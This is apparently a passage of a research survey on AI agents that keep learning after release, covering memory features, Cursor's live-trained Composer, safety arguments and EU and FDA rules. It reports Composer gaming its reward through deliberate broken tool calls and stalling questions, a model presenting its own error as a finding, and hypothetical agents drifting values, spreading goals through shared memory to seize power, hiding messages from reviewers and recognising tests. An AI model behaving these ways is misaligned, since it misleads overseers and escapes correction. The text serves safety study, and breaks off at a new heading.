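Slay the Spire, a video game in which the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower, provides a rough version of such a comparison. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, in which models play the game through a computer screen. Within six months, frontier models went from barely beating the game to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, with Astra winning 98%.

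The original game is nearly ten years old, and models learned a lot about it in training, so Epoch also tested them on the 2026 sequel. At the hardest settings, Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, while top human players won an estimated 85% and 95% (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but Astra also came closer to the top players in the sequel, so its success doesn't seem to depend entirely on what it learned about the original in training. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears, because the two games have much in common.

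None of these win rates shows that a model learned by playing. The spring model lost most of its runs, and Astra, a different model, won in the autumn because OpenAI had trained it differently, not because it remembered the earlier defeats. A single win rate over many runs also doesn't show whether a model played its fiftieth run better than its first. EBR-bench is meant to test for such improvement by comparing games with and without practice.

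Amber Eye, a program built only for Slay the Spire, learned from its own games. 8e9f, in *Amber Eye*, reports that it started with almost no knowledge of the game and updated its weights while playing 13.8 million games against the computer over about a month. It then won 90 of 100 runs with one character at the top difficulty. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes another system trained specifically for the sequel, and cites separate tests in which general models matched the average human player but remained far behind experts. Astra can play many games, but its higher win rate came from a new release rather than from experience.

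### When the game ends

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent's notes and preserved reasoning last for only one game. The agent may carry the rule about striped cells from level one to level five, but it doesn't take its experience of that game into the next game. Each EdgeBench attempt also starts from scratch, even if the same model spent 12 hours on the same task the day before. An expense agent with the same limits could learn to process an unfamiliar supplier's invoices one afternoon and have to relearn it the next morning.

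The closest result comes from Agno, a company that sells agent software. It gave a small model notes written by a stronger one, and the small model's score on the public games rose from 37.33 to 96.42. The notes did remain available after the run that produced them. But if they described the same games the small model then played, the improvement shows reuse of earlier learning, as does practising the same board game in EBR-bench.

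Researchers could easily use the private games to test also whether learning carries over to new games. One copy of an agent could play 30 of the games in a row, keeping whatever notes or reasoning it chose, and then play the other 25. A second copy would play the same 25 with no memory of the first 30. If the first copy needed fewer actions on those 25, it would have learned something from the first 30 that helped it in unfamiliar games.

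## What deployed products do

Most leading AI products retain experience as text. ChatGPT and Claude keep notes about each user, and coding agents read instruction files at the start of a session, but a user's correction doesn't change the model's weights. Composer, Cursor's coding model, is the main exception. In March 2026 Cursor described retraining it on live use as often as every five hours.

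### Notes about the user

In October 2026 ChatGPT could draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users could ask it to remember something, and it also saved things without being asked. The older version of memory kept an explicit list of items, while the newer one kept a broader, continually updated summary.

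If Priya used ChatGPT for her expense claims, she could type a correction into the summary. She couldn't be sure she had seen everything, though, because the summary leaves out details and the list of sources under an answer may be incomplete. Undoing an update to a memory bank can also take more than deleting one entry. If she deletes the chat in which she explained the dinner rule, a separate memory of the rule can survive, and choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the original in place. To get rid of the rule, she has to remove it from the summary, the saved memories, the chats, her files and any connected app. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

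Claude's memory is a set of separate topics that the user can open, edit or delete. Claude saves them during the conversation, so a changed deadline is available in the next chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* as of August 2026. An older version wrote one summary of the user's chats and updated it every 24 hours. Separate topics should be less prone to the kind of collapse that occurred in Dynamic Cheatsheet.

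Switching between the two versions could lose stored memories even without a change to the model's weights. Anthropic let users export their old memory until September 9 and paste back anything Claude seemed to have lost.

Both products attach these notes to one person's account. If Priya teaches Claude the dinner rule, a colleague who covers for her has to teach it again. On Team and Enterprise plans, memory is off until an owner turns it on. Owners can't open or edit an employee's memories, but the organisation's data exports include them. If an owner turns memory off, Anthropic permanently deletes everyone's memories.

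By default, Claude doesn't store information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics, though users can allow it to. It never stores government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. An agent that pays expense claims would have to get account numbers elsewhere.

### Files that a coding agent reads

Coding agents keep much of their memory in ordinary text files. In June 2026, Claude Code loaded its CLAUDE.md files, which people write, at the start of each session. Anthropic advises users to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they retype a correction from the last session. A team can store the file with its code so that every member's agent reads it, and a company can install one on all its machines. Lessons reach other users this way only if a person decides to share them.

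Claude Code also writes its own notes, such as build commands and debugging findings. It keeps an index, MEMORY.md, and moves the details into topic files that it opens when it needs them. At the start of a session, the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index into the prompt, whichever comes first. The notes stay on one machine.

Longer procedures go into skills, which are usually files called SKILL.md. A skill loads only when the user calls it or Claude judges it relevant. This saves space in the context window, but it also creates the search problem described by the formula in *Memento-Skills*, since a skill can't help if Claude fails to load it (a small μ in the formula).

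All of these files are advice to the model. If two rules contradict each other, Claude may follow either. Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less reliably. It recommends a hook for anything that has to happen every time. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed point, whatever the model does. Priya's company could use one to hold every claim for a client dinner over £50 that has no names attached.

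| Feature | What it stores | Who writes it | Who can read or delete it | Does it reach other users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Preferences and details from chats, files and apps | ChatGPT, or the user on request | The user, though the summary is incomplete | Only through training, if the user's settings allow it |
| Claude memory | Topics from chats and tasks | Claude, or the user on request | The user; an employer can export it | No |
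| CLAUDE.md | Standing instructions | Users or their employer | Anyone with access to the file | Yes, if someone shares it |
| Skill files | Procedures for particular tasks | People or agents | Anyone with access to the file | Yes, if someone shares them |
| Claude Code's own notes | Commands, debugging insights, preferences | Claude | The user | No |

Memories stored as text are also easy to move. Anthropic suggests that users bring memories to Claude from another service by asking that service for all the stored context, then importing the answer. This fits Letta's argument that notes carry over to a new model better than trained weights do.

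None of this shows that memory makes the products better at a job. OpenAI writes that memory can save users from repeating themselves, and Anthropic writes that it makes Claude a "knowledgeable collaborator", but neither gives a figure. They could measure the effect by switching memory off in a random share of chats, with the users' consent, and using those chats as a stateless baseline for real work. Perhaps they have done so privately. Few firms publish such comparisons, so the best evidence about memory still comes from benchmarks, where memory sometimes made agents worse.

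### Composer's five-hour cycle

Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor, March 26, 2026) argues that the person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself. Cursor therefore trains Composer on what real users do, a method it first used for Tab, its code-completion model.

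Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, its own software engineering benchmark, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Users get them through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

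Cursor works this quickly so that the data come from the same version of the model it is training, or nearly the same one. If it used month-old sessions, training would partly correct habits the model no longer had, and could more easily push a behaviour past the point where it helped.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. All three measures improved, and such results are rarely published for a product in use. They are hard to evaluate because Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The measures are also close to the feedback that training rewards, so they don't independently show that the code got better, since a user may keep a faulty edit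 because nobody has noticed the fault.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One was to deliberately make an invalid tool call when it was likely to fail at the task, because Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one.

It may seem strange that a model could learn this from examples that its training left out. A likely explanation is that training kept lowering the probability of valid attempts that failed, and never lowered that of broken calls. Suppose that on some hard task Composer makes a valid attempt 95% of the time and a broken call 5% of the time. If training cuts the odds of a valid attempt to a tenth, the share of broken calls rises to

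5 / (9.5 + 5) = 34%

although nothing ever rewarded one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, a trick that is harder to tell from good behaviour. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. An expense agent could do the same by returning every difficult claim with a query. Priya would want some of those queries, so penalising every question would be a mistake. Cursor noticed the problem while monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, which would otherwise have dropped steeply.

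Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every part of the system that collects and scores data is a possible weak point. They also argue that cheating is harder to get away with, since real users want their work done, and that each attempt amounts to a bug report. This is true of cheating that annoys users. They say a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. Both of these cases arose because the reward didn't, and engineers had to find the gap each time.

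### An agent that learns and a company that learns

Composer undergoes persistent updates during deployment, as defined at the start, but these may not preserve what an individual user tells it. If a programmer tells it on Monday that her team never uses a certain library, her message is pooled with billions of tokens from other people, many of whom use that library, and Tuesday's new weights may well contain no trace of it. She still has to write the rule down if she wants Composer to remember it.

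In the (θ, M) notation, the update rule U takes one agent's history and returns that agent's next state. Cursor's cycle instead uses everyone's history to produce one θ for all agents, and engineers decide what counts as a good outcome. Gao and colleagues would call this passive learning, because a schedule triggers it rather than the agent. The cycle might keep running for a month without Cursor's staff, but nobody would repair the next broken reward.

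The company's learning is even clearer between major releases. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the model first on more text and code to improve its knowledge, then with large-scale reinforcement learning on programming. For the next model, Composer 2.5, Cursor used more training, harder practice environments and new learning methods. Both models start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer can go back to a starting point like this and discard the weights that live use produced. An agent whose lessons were only in those weights would lose them, but the developer keeps the lessons as long as it has the data and its engineers remember what went wrong.

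Data from chat products can also be used to train later models, though this happens more slowly. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts if the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. By default, it doesn't train on content from business, enterprise or education accounts. So if Priya's company has a business account, her correction normally won't be used to train the next model. Workplaces have many of the private rules that broad training misses, but workplace data is also what companies are least willing to share.

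Other developers can build a similar loop without Cursor's engineers. CLaaS is a prototype of such a loop, and Prime Intellect offers a platform for training agents on production data. The platform shows that this training is possible, but it gives little evidence of how many firms run it on a live product or whether their agents improve.

### Epoch's trial on its own work

If products learned on the job as well as people do, they should become useful colleagues even at tasks they first do badly. Epoch AI has tested how useful they are. Its trial began with six models and 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, October 2026).

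In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), reviewers graded each piece of work against the standard Epoch applies to its employees, where 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That doesn't mean they did 65% of the job, because they may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work.

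In its pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including the two newer ones in its title. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

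Some of the October failures would hinder learning. For example, an agent that mistakes its own error for a discovery could save the error as a lesson. The cluttered chart is more direct evidence of a problem with learning, because the model failed to pick up a pattern from examples available to it. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally worse at this kind of task than at clearly defined ones such as coding.

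But the trial compares models with employees, rather than comparing an agent that has experience to the same agent without it. A low score could therefore come from poor skill, poor learning or not knowing how Epoch works. A new employee might also fail in the first week. To measure learning, Epoch could give one agent a year of editors' comments on its drafts, give no comments to a copy of that agent, and then test both on the same new task.

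When a new model does better on such tasks than the previous one, that also counts as learning by the company, since no agent had to remember its earlier mistakes. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making, using a skill the model already had when it was deployed.

### Why users don't get their own weights

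An obvious remedy for Composer's pooling would be to train a separate set of weights for each customer. One obstacle is that a single customer provides too little evidence. Jackson and colleagues found the signal from users so noisy that even fresh data needs large batches. Suppose users keep 80% of a model's edits, and an update would raise this to 81%. For the difference to reach two standard errors, Cursor would need about

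4 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.01² ≈ 12,600

edits from each version. Cursor can collect that many quickly. Priya, at 50 claims a day, would need about a working year for each version. Her written corrections would teach the model more than kept edits do, but someone would still have to check that the update had worked.

Testing updates is expensive when every user has a separate model. If one round of tests costs $100, a company that updates a shared model every five hours spends about $3,400 a week on testing. Testing weekly updates to a million separate models would cost $100 million a week. Skipping the tests would be risky because training on one person's habits can damage a model's other skills, even with the newer methods for preventing forgetting.

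**Serving** a customised model to each user is less of a barrier than it was. A full copy of a trillion-weight model takes a terabyte per user at one byte per weight. A LoRA add-on with 26 million weights takes about 52 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so add-ons for a million users would fit in about 52 terabytes. The provider still has to load the right add-on for each request, and it can't share all of the computation between users as it can with a single model.

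Privacy is hard to protect when a product stores notes, and harder when it updates the model's weights. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* points out that memory can bring up information in later tasks where the user never meant to share it. The user can at least find the note and delete it. If a client's name has gone into the weights, the provider may have to restore an earlier version and lose everything the model has learned since. If customers share a model, the name might also appear in another customer's answer. Giving each customer separate weights avoids that leak, but the name is still hard to delete.

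There is a similar trade-off with poisoned input. One malicious account has little influence on an update that pools billions of tokens, although someone who controlled many accounts might have more. In a personal model, a single deceptive invoice could make up a large part of the day's training data. The damage would affect only one customer, but it would be harder to spot than a strange line in a notes file.

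Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or kinds of work. A firm with thousands of programmers produces much more feedback than one person, has many shared conventions and could pay for its own tests. Cursor also expects agents to work for hours before a user responds, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

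## Arguments about safety and the rules for systems that change after release

Most safety testing assumes that the model people use is the model evaluators tested. An agent that keeps learning weakens this assumption, even if it learns only by writing notes. It might acquire new goals or learn things its developer had tried to keep from it, but it might also be easier to inspect and correct. Almost all of these claims rest on argument rather than experiment. Regulators already have rules for some products that change after approval, and these rules work best when the maker can describe the changes in advance.

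### From the release test to month six

Suppose that before Priya's company installs its expense agent, an evaluator tests it on 1,000 awkward claims. In some of them, an employee has no receipt and insists that the finance director approved the expense. The agent always refuses to pay without written confirmation, and passes. In the notation used earlier, the evaluator has tested (θ₀, M₀), where the memory M₀ is empty.

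In the first month the agent writes down the client dinner rule. In the third it notes, correctly, that employees who object to a refusal are usually right, since 38 of the 40 who objected later found their paperwork. By the sixth month it has shortened this note to "if someone objects, approve the claim and ask for paperwork later". The agent now approves a claim that it refused in the release test, although its weights are still θ₀ and nobody attacked it.

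The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a similar scenario with a coding assistant that updates its weights. Most users who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. It may also pick up hacking techniques from the security researchers it helps, or learn to recognise tests and behave more carefully during them. The article distinguishes notes from weight updates because harmful notes are easier to remove. This helps a great deal with repair but less with testing, because someone still has to discover that the expense agent's note is causing trouble.

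A frozen system is in the same state for every user on every day, but each user's copy of a learning system has its own state, which changes with use. A release test therefore covers only the starting state. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), count notes and even long conversations as sources of such changes. Many methods for training good behaviour have the same limitation as release tests because they assume a single static model, as Stephanie Chan points out in the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025).

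### Training that nobody selected for safety

Before release, a developer can choose what a model practises, removing tasks that reward cheating and adding examples of honest behaviour. But after release, an agent that learns on the job practises whatever its users need. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, compares this learning to how jobs change people. Someone who bills by the hour can become less honest about time, and a salesperson can become more manipulative. The post also cites a 2026 experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

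This could change an agent's goals only if much of its training happens during deployment, some of its jobs reward bad conduct, and the resulting habits spread beyond those jobs. Ordinary fine-tuning provides some evidence for the last condition. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention models that learned one narrow kind of misbehaviour and then misbehaved more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They also mention a model that was rewarded for a "nerdy" personality and started bringing up goblins.

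The weakest premise is that nobody will select the training data. Cursor's engineers choose Composer's rewards and test each version before release, and a developer could add some safety training to every update. The post suggests regular character training, which aims to give a model stable traits and values, and expresses cautious optimism that this training will become harder to override. But Cursor's engineers fixed Composer's reward only after the model had learned to exploit it. The argument applies most strongly where no developer is watching, such as when a company downloads an open model and lets it train on the company's own work.

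### Reflection that simplifies values

An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare.

The expense agent might at first try to treat staff fairly, protect the company's money and follow Priya's instructions. After a month of cases in which these aims conflict, it could conclude that every expense rule exists to save money, and write that down. It might then delay valid claims so that employees give up on them.

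An agent with a lasting memory can keep such a conclusion after the conversation that produced it. According to the post, several things are likely to prompt reflection, including conflicts between goals and unclear human preferences. Developers may also encourage it. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse those values after careful reflection. A change in an agent's picture of the world could also trigger reflection. For example, an agent that cared about conscious beings might decide that consciousness doesn't exist, and then have to work out what it cares about instead.

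*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the next post in the series, considers two objections. The first is that agents may reflect on their strategies but never on their highest goals. The second is that they may reflect on those goals but keep them, because training gave them good enough values. In reply to the first, the post argues that an agent planning how to reach a goal must sometimes ask whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, so it already has the habit of questioning goals. This shows that an agent could question its highest goals, but it gives little reason to think that it will, since people often question their subgoals without revising their ethics.

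Reflection can also improve values, as when people extend moral concern to animals, so preventing it altogether may be a mistake. The posts propose an experiment: train a model to pursue one goal in some settings and a conflicting goal in others, then put it in a setting where both apply and see what it decides and whether the decision lasts.

### Goals that spread between copies

Thousands of copies of a model may work at the same time. If they share a memory bank or a stream of weight updates, one copy can affect the rest. Alex Mallen describes the danger in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (May 2025). Suppose one copy dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It secretly writes a note that makes later copies care more about the subject, and some of them write stronger notes. Eventually some copies care enough to try to gain power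 over the company, perhaps by tampering with the data for the next model.

Mallen's central premise is that goals differ in how well they spread. A copy that cares only about its current spreadsheet has no reason to influence later copies, but one that wants long-term influence does, so the goals most likely to spread would be among the most dangerous.

Even if a system has a motive to spread a goal, later copies also have to adopt it. Suppose ten copies carry such a note, and each leads an average of r others to carry it before being deleted. If r is 1.2, about 380 copies carry the goal after 20 rounds. If r is 0.8, the goal has almost certainly died out by then. Anyone making this argument therefore has to give a reason to think that r will be above 1.

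A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* doubts that plain-text notes would turn a well-behaved model into a schemer, meaning one that pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The model's weights stay fixed, and it is hard to find any text that would have this effect. Selection among notes is also weaker than selection during training, so if training didn't produce a schemer, deployment probably won't. Notes that help with the current task should displace notes that help only months later. The commenter expects bad habits that are already common in training, such as careless work and gaming of rewards, to spread first.

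Mallen replies that work continues during deployment in a way that it doesn't in training. A model in a training exercise has little reason to think about next month, but an agent on a long project does, and it may try to protect its current aims so that it can finish. The commenter accepts that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, and that the risk could be greater if memories were no longer stored as text. The commenter's objection seems strong for readable notes but much weaker for shared weights or memories that only the model can interpret. Mallen called the risk "currently speculative" and knew of no clear example.

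The nearest real cases of AI systems copying themselves are indirect. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that bring the same persona back in other people's chats. Storing an agent's personality as text also has a safety disadvantage, because the agent can copy itself by copying a few files, without stealing the weights.

These three processes could reinforce one another. An agent might learn a bad habit while doing tasks, turn it into a principle by reflecting on it, and pass the principle on through shared memory. But each step has its own uncertain premises, so the whole sequence is less likely than any single step.

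### Two safeguards that lose force

Even if an agent's goals never change, learning makes release tests less informative. Evaluators can automatically test a new model in thousands of scenarios, and could give it an invented memory in each. But a real memory develops through a chain of events. The expense agent's bad note came from 40 objections prompted by its earlier refusals, which depended on still earlier notes. Simulating months of these interactions for many kinds of user would take a lot of computation.

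Pacchiardi and colleagues still propose a limited version of this. An evaluator would run many copies of an agent through long simulated deployments, test them at intervals, and use the results to train a program that forecasts how a deployed copy will develop. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the order of events, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings, since these can change how even a fixed model behaves.

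If none of 1,000 simulated careers goes wrong, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. With a million users, up to about 3,000 agents could still go wrong. The estimate holds only if the simulated careers resemble real ones.

Forecasting could also fail for two deeper reasons. As in weather, tiny differences between two agents might grow until prediction becomes impossible. An agent might also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour and rarely leave it, and the simulations might never reach the bad ones. A single run can reveal either problem, but no number of good runs can prove that both are absent. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these problems are in practice, and want evaluators to find out using existing memory systems.

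The other safeguard is filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material, such as details of biological weapons, from the training data. An ordinary model with web access can look up some of this material, but it can process only a limited amount at once and does not retain it afterwards. An agent that learns could study the subject over months. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that a malicious user could supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

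How serious this is depends on the earlier dispute about linear algebra. If Byrnes is right that a model with fixed weights can't master a deep new field from text in its prompt, an agent can't use notes to fully recover a field that the developer filtered out. Filtering would then keep much of its value for agents that only take notes, but lose it for agents that update their weights. If Byrnes is wrong, filtering loses value for both kinds of agent. When an agent takes notes, the developer can at least filter what it keeps as well as what it reads.

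### What learning could do for safety

Memory could also make an agent easier to oversee. A reviewer who reads the expense agent's notes can find the rule "if someone objects, approve the claim" before it costs the company much. A commenter on the post adds that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than what it tells people.

This benefit depends on someone reading the notes and on the agent writing them honestly. One respondent in *Perspectives on continual learning*, the small survey described earlier, warned that the volume of text might make human review "near-impossible". Another model could read it all, but an agent might hide a message in sentences that look ordinary.

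**Faster correction** is another possible benefit. When a deployed model misbehaves in an unusual situation, developers often add an instruction to its prompt. If the model could learn well from a few examples, they could teach it the right behaviour within hours, and the model might also behave correctly in similar situations. However, it isn't clear that methods which teach skills quickly will teach values equally well, and a model that learns quickly would also learn the wrong lesson quickly.

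Memory could also improve an agent's account of its own actions. If Priya asks in June why the agent held up a claim in March, an agent with no record can only guess at a plausible reason. Some developers remove a model's earlier reasoning from its prompt even within a task, so a model asked to confess a mistake may no longer have the relevant facts. A detailed memory would give an honest agent those facts. It would also help a dishonest agent invent a more convincing cover story, though Priya could check that story against the record.

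### What each remedy costs

Most proposals either make updates easier to see or make them easier to limit.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep updates in readable text | Lower performance on some tasks | Too much to read, and text can hide messages |
| Repeat safety tests during use | Staff and computing time for every round | The agent may learn to recognise the tests |
| Approve updates, and reverse bad ones | Slower learning and storage for old versions | A strict check may block useful updates |
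| Limit how far the agent may change | Less learning | The amount of change is a poor guide to its danger |

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours storing what agents learn as text, and proposes that future agents resemble Claude Code, with notes that people can read and edit. One way to extend this is prompt optimisation, in which a model reads examples of an agent's work along with their rewards, then writes better instructions for the agent. Any new strategy is therefore written in plain language. The method's developers concede that it doesn't match reinforcement learning and that one prompt may not hold every useful strategy. The post therefore suggests using text for the updates that matter most for safety and weights for the rest. It also argues for acting early, because switching to another kind of memory will be expensive once companies have built their tools around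 readable ones.

The most direct way to deal with outdated test results is to test again, but Redwood Research notes that the people who could do this may be busy with the next model. A developer can also ask the model to look for suspicious notes in the shared memory. This should work early on, when most copies are still well-behaved, but could fail later if the copy that reads a note agrees with it. A copy without access to the shared memory avoids that problem, but may not understand what it is reading. The Oxford Martin article suggests checking inside the network after each update whether the parts responsible for refusals are still intact. As of January 2026, it found no mature tools for tracking such parts as a model learns.

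An approval check can be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), a paper about robots and other agents that act in physical or simulated environments, points out that a check that rejects every update looks perfectly safe because it never lets a harmful one through, but the agent learns nothing. Suppose a company accepts an update only if tests show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, which takes about 300 tests without a failure. If the company runs only 100 tests per update, even an update that never fails can't pass. The paper recommends recording both the useful updates the check rejected and the harmful ones it accepted.

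A harmful update is easy to reverse if someone notices it soon. After six months, going back to the tested version also discards everything useful the system has learned in that time, unless the company can separate it from the harmful changes.

A limit on total change needs a measure of change. The obvious one is the distance between two sets of probabilities described in the section on self-distillation, but it can mislead. If an agent that opened 10% of its messages with a greeting now opens 90% of them that way, the distance is about 1.76 per message. Suppose another agent's chance of approving a certain kind of fraudulent claim rises from 0.1% to 90%, but only one claim in 10,000 is of that kind. The distance on those claims is 5.9, so the average over all claims is about 0.0006. By this measure, the harmless change is roughly 3,000 times larger than the harmful one. A useful limit has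 to give more weight to dangerous situations, so someone has to know what those situations are.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest choosing update rules that shrink differences between agents, so that forecasts stay reliable. But such rules would also make agents forget what they learned. If every task reduces differences by 10%, only 0.5% of any difference remains after 50 tasks, including the difference between an agent that learned a particular lesson and one that didn't. The researchers also propose pausing an agent's learning when forecasts become unreliable, which avoids this forgetting but prevents the agent from learning anything new.

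### European rules for systems that continue to learn

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose job candidates or built into medical devices. An agent that only checks receipts is probably not high-risk, but one that uses expense claims to judge employees' conduct might be.

Article 15(4) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruiting tool might rank graduates of one university too highly. The company then hires more of them, and learning from those hires reinforces the tool's ranking.

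Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and appear in the system's technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered them. For most stand-alone systems, including recruiting tools, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The Commission notes that its online text of Article 43 does not yet include the changes made by a 2026 amendment.

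That amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed these duties. Most of them were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states.

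The term "pre-determined" suits a system with a narrow job better than a general agent. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, considers changes to a retailer's recruiting tool. If the retailer starts using the tool to decide promotions as well, feeds it attendance records and has it analyse videos, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the tool every year on new applications of the same kind counts, because its treatment of different groups may shift. Adjusting its scoring through the normal settings is also a less clear case, even though neither the code nor the training data changes. By the same reasoning, an agent's accumulated notes might matter legally even if its weights stay fixed.

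Another case involves four systems in a hospital. One estimates how risky an operation is, and two others use its score, one to advise on anaesthetic and the other to set alarms after surgery. The risk system's maker updates it under a plan declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate. But the alarm system was designed for the old scores and may now miss patients who are getting worse. No single product has changed in a way that requires a new assessment, yet the hospital's combined system has become less safe. Agents that share memories or pass work to each other could cause the same problem.

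General-purpose assistants are an even harder case because they usually have no initial assessment to compare with. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and according to a recital in the AI Act Explorer, this is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Monitoring may matter more than the exemption for an agent if nobody can list in advance what it will learn.

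### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a significant change outside the plan generally still needs one.

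A plan for a device that warns of sepsis, for example, might allow retraining every three months on data from new patients, provided that the device still catches at least 90% of cases in a fixed test. The regulator approves the retraining procedure and the performance standard without knowing what the new weights will be. This works because the device has one purpose and a measurable error rate.

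A similar plan could work for a general agent if it specified which types of lesson the agent could adopt. Priya's company might let its agent add rules about which documents a claim needs, but never let it raise its own spending limit or drop a check. Such a plan would have blocked the note about employees who object. It would be much harder to write for an agent that does research or runs a project, because the most valuable lessons in that work are often ones nobody foresaw.

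### What makes a developer test again

The large developers also have their own safety frameworks, which are mostly voluntary and change often. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power (which also counts better training methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for new tests after a sixfold increase in effective computing power or three months of fine-tuning progress.

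Such triggers suit models that improve through planned training runs. An agent deployed at one company can change a great deal in six months even if its developer does no further training, and it is unclear whether the notes it accumulates would count as an improvement to the model.

OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closer to covering this case. It applies to updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and to significant changes in deployment, such as a major new feature, that make earlier safety reports no longer applicable. Launching a new kind of memory could therefore require new tests. Changes in the memory's contents over the following six months would not trigger the rule, because they would not result from a decision by OpenAI.

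The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally. This could matter because *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that companies will keep their least restricted learning agents in-house and release tested snapshots of them to the public.

All three frameworks mainly cover dangerous capabilities. The expense agent did not become more capable when it started to believe everyone who objected, so a trigger based on capability would not have detected the change. In May 2025, Mallen knew of no frontier developer whose safety policy addressed the spread of goals through memory.

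## Experiments on how learning changes an agent's safety

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how agents behave before and after learning. Most of the agents became more likely to do harm, sometimes after learning only from harmless work. An attacker can plant bad material for the agent to learn from, a poor reward can favour bad behaviour, and ordinary use can have harmful side effects. Almost all of the experiments use simulated tasks, and some of the largest effects come from tests that researchers tuned to produce them.

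### Misevolution

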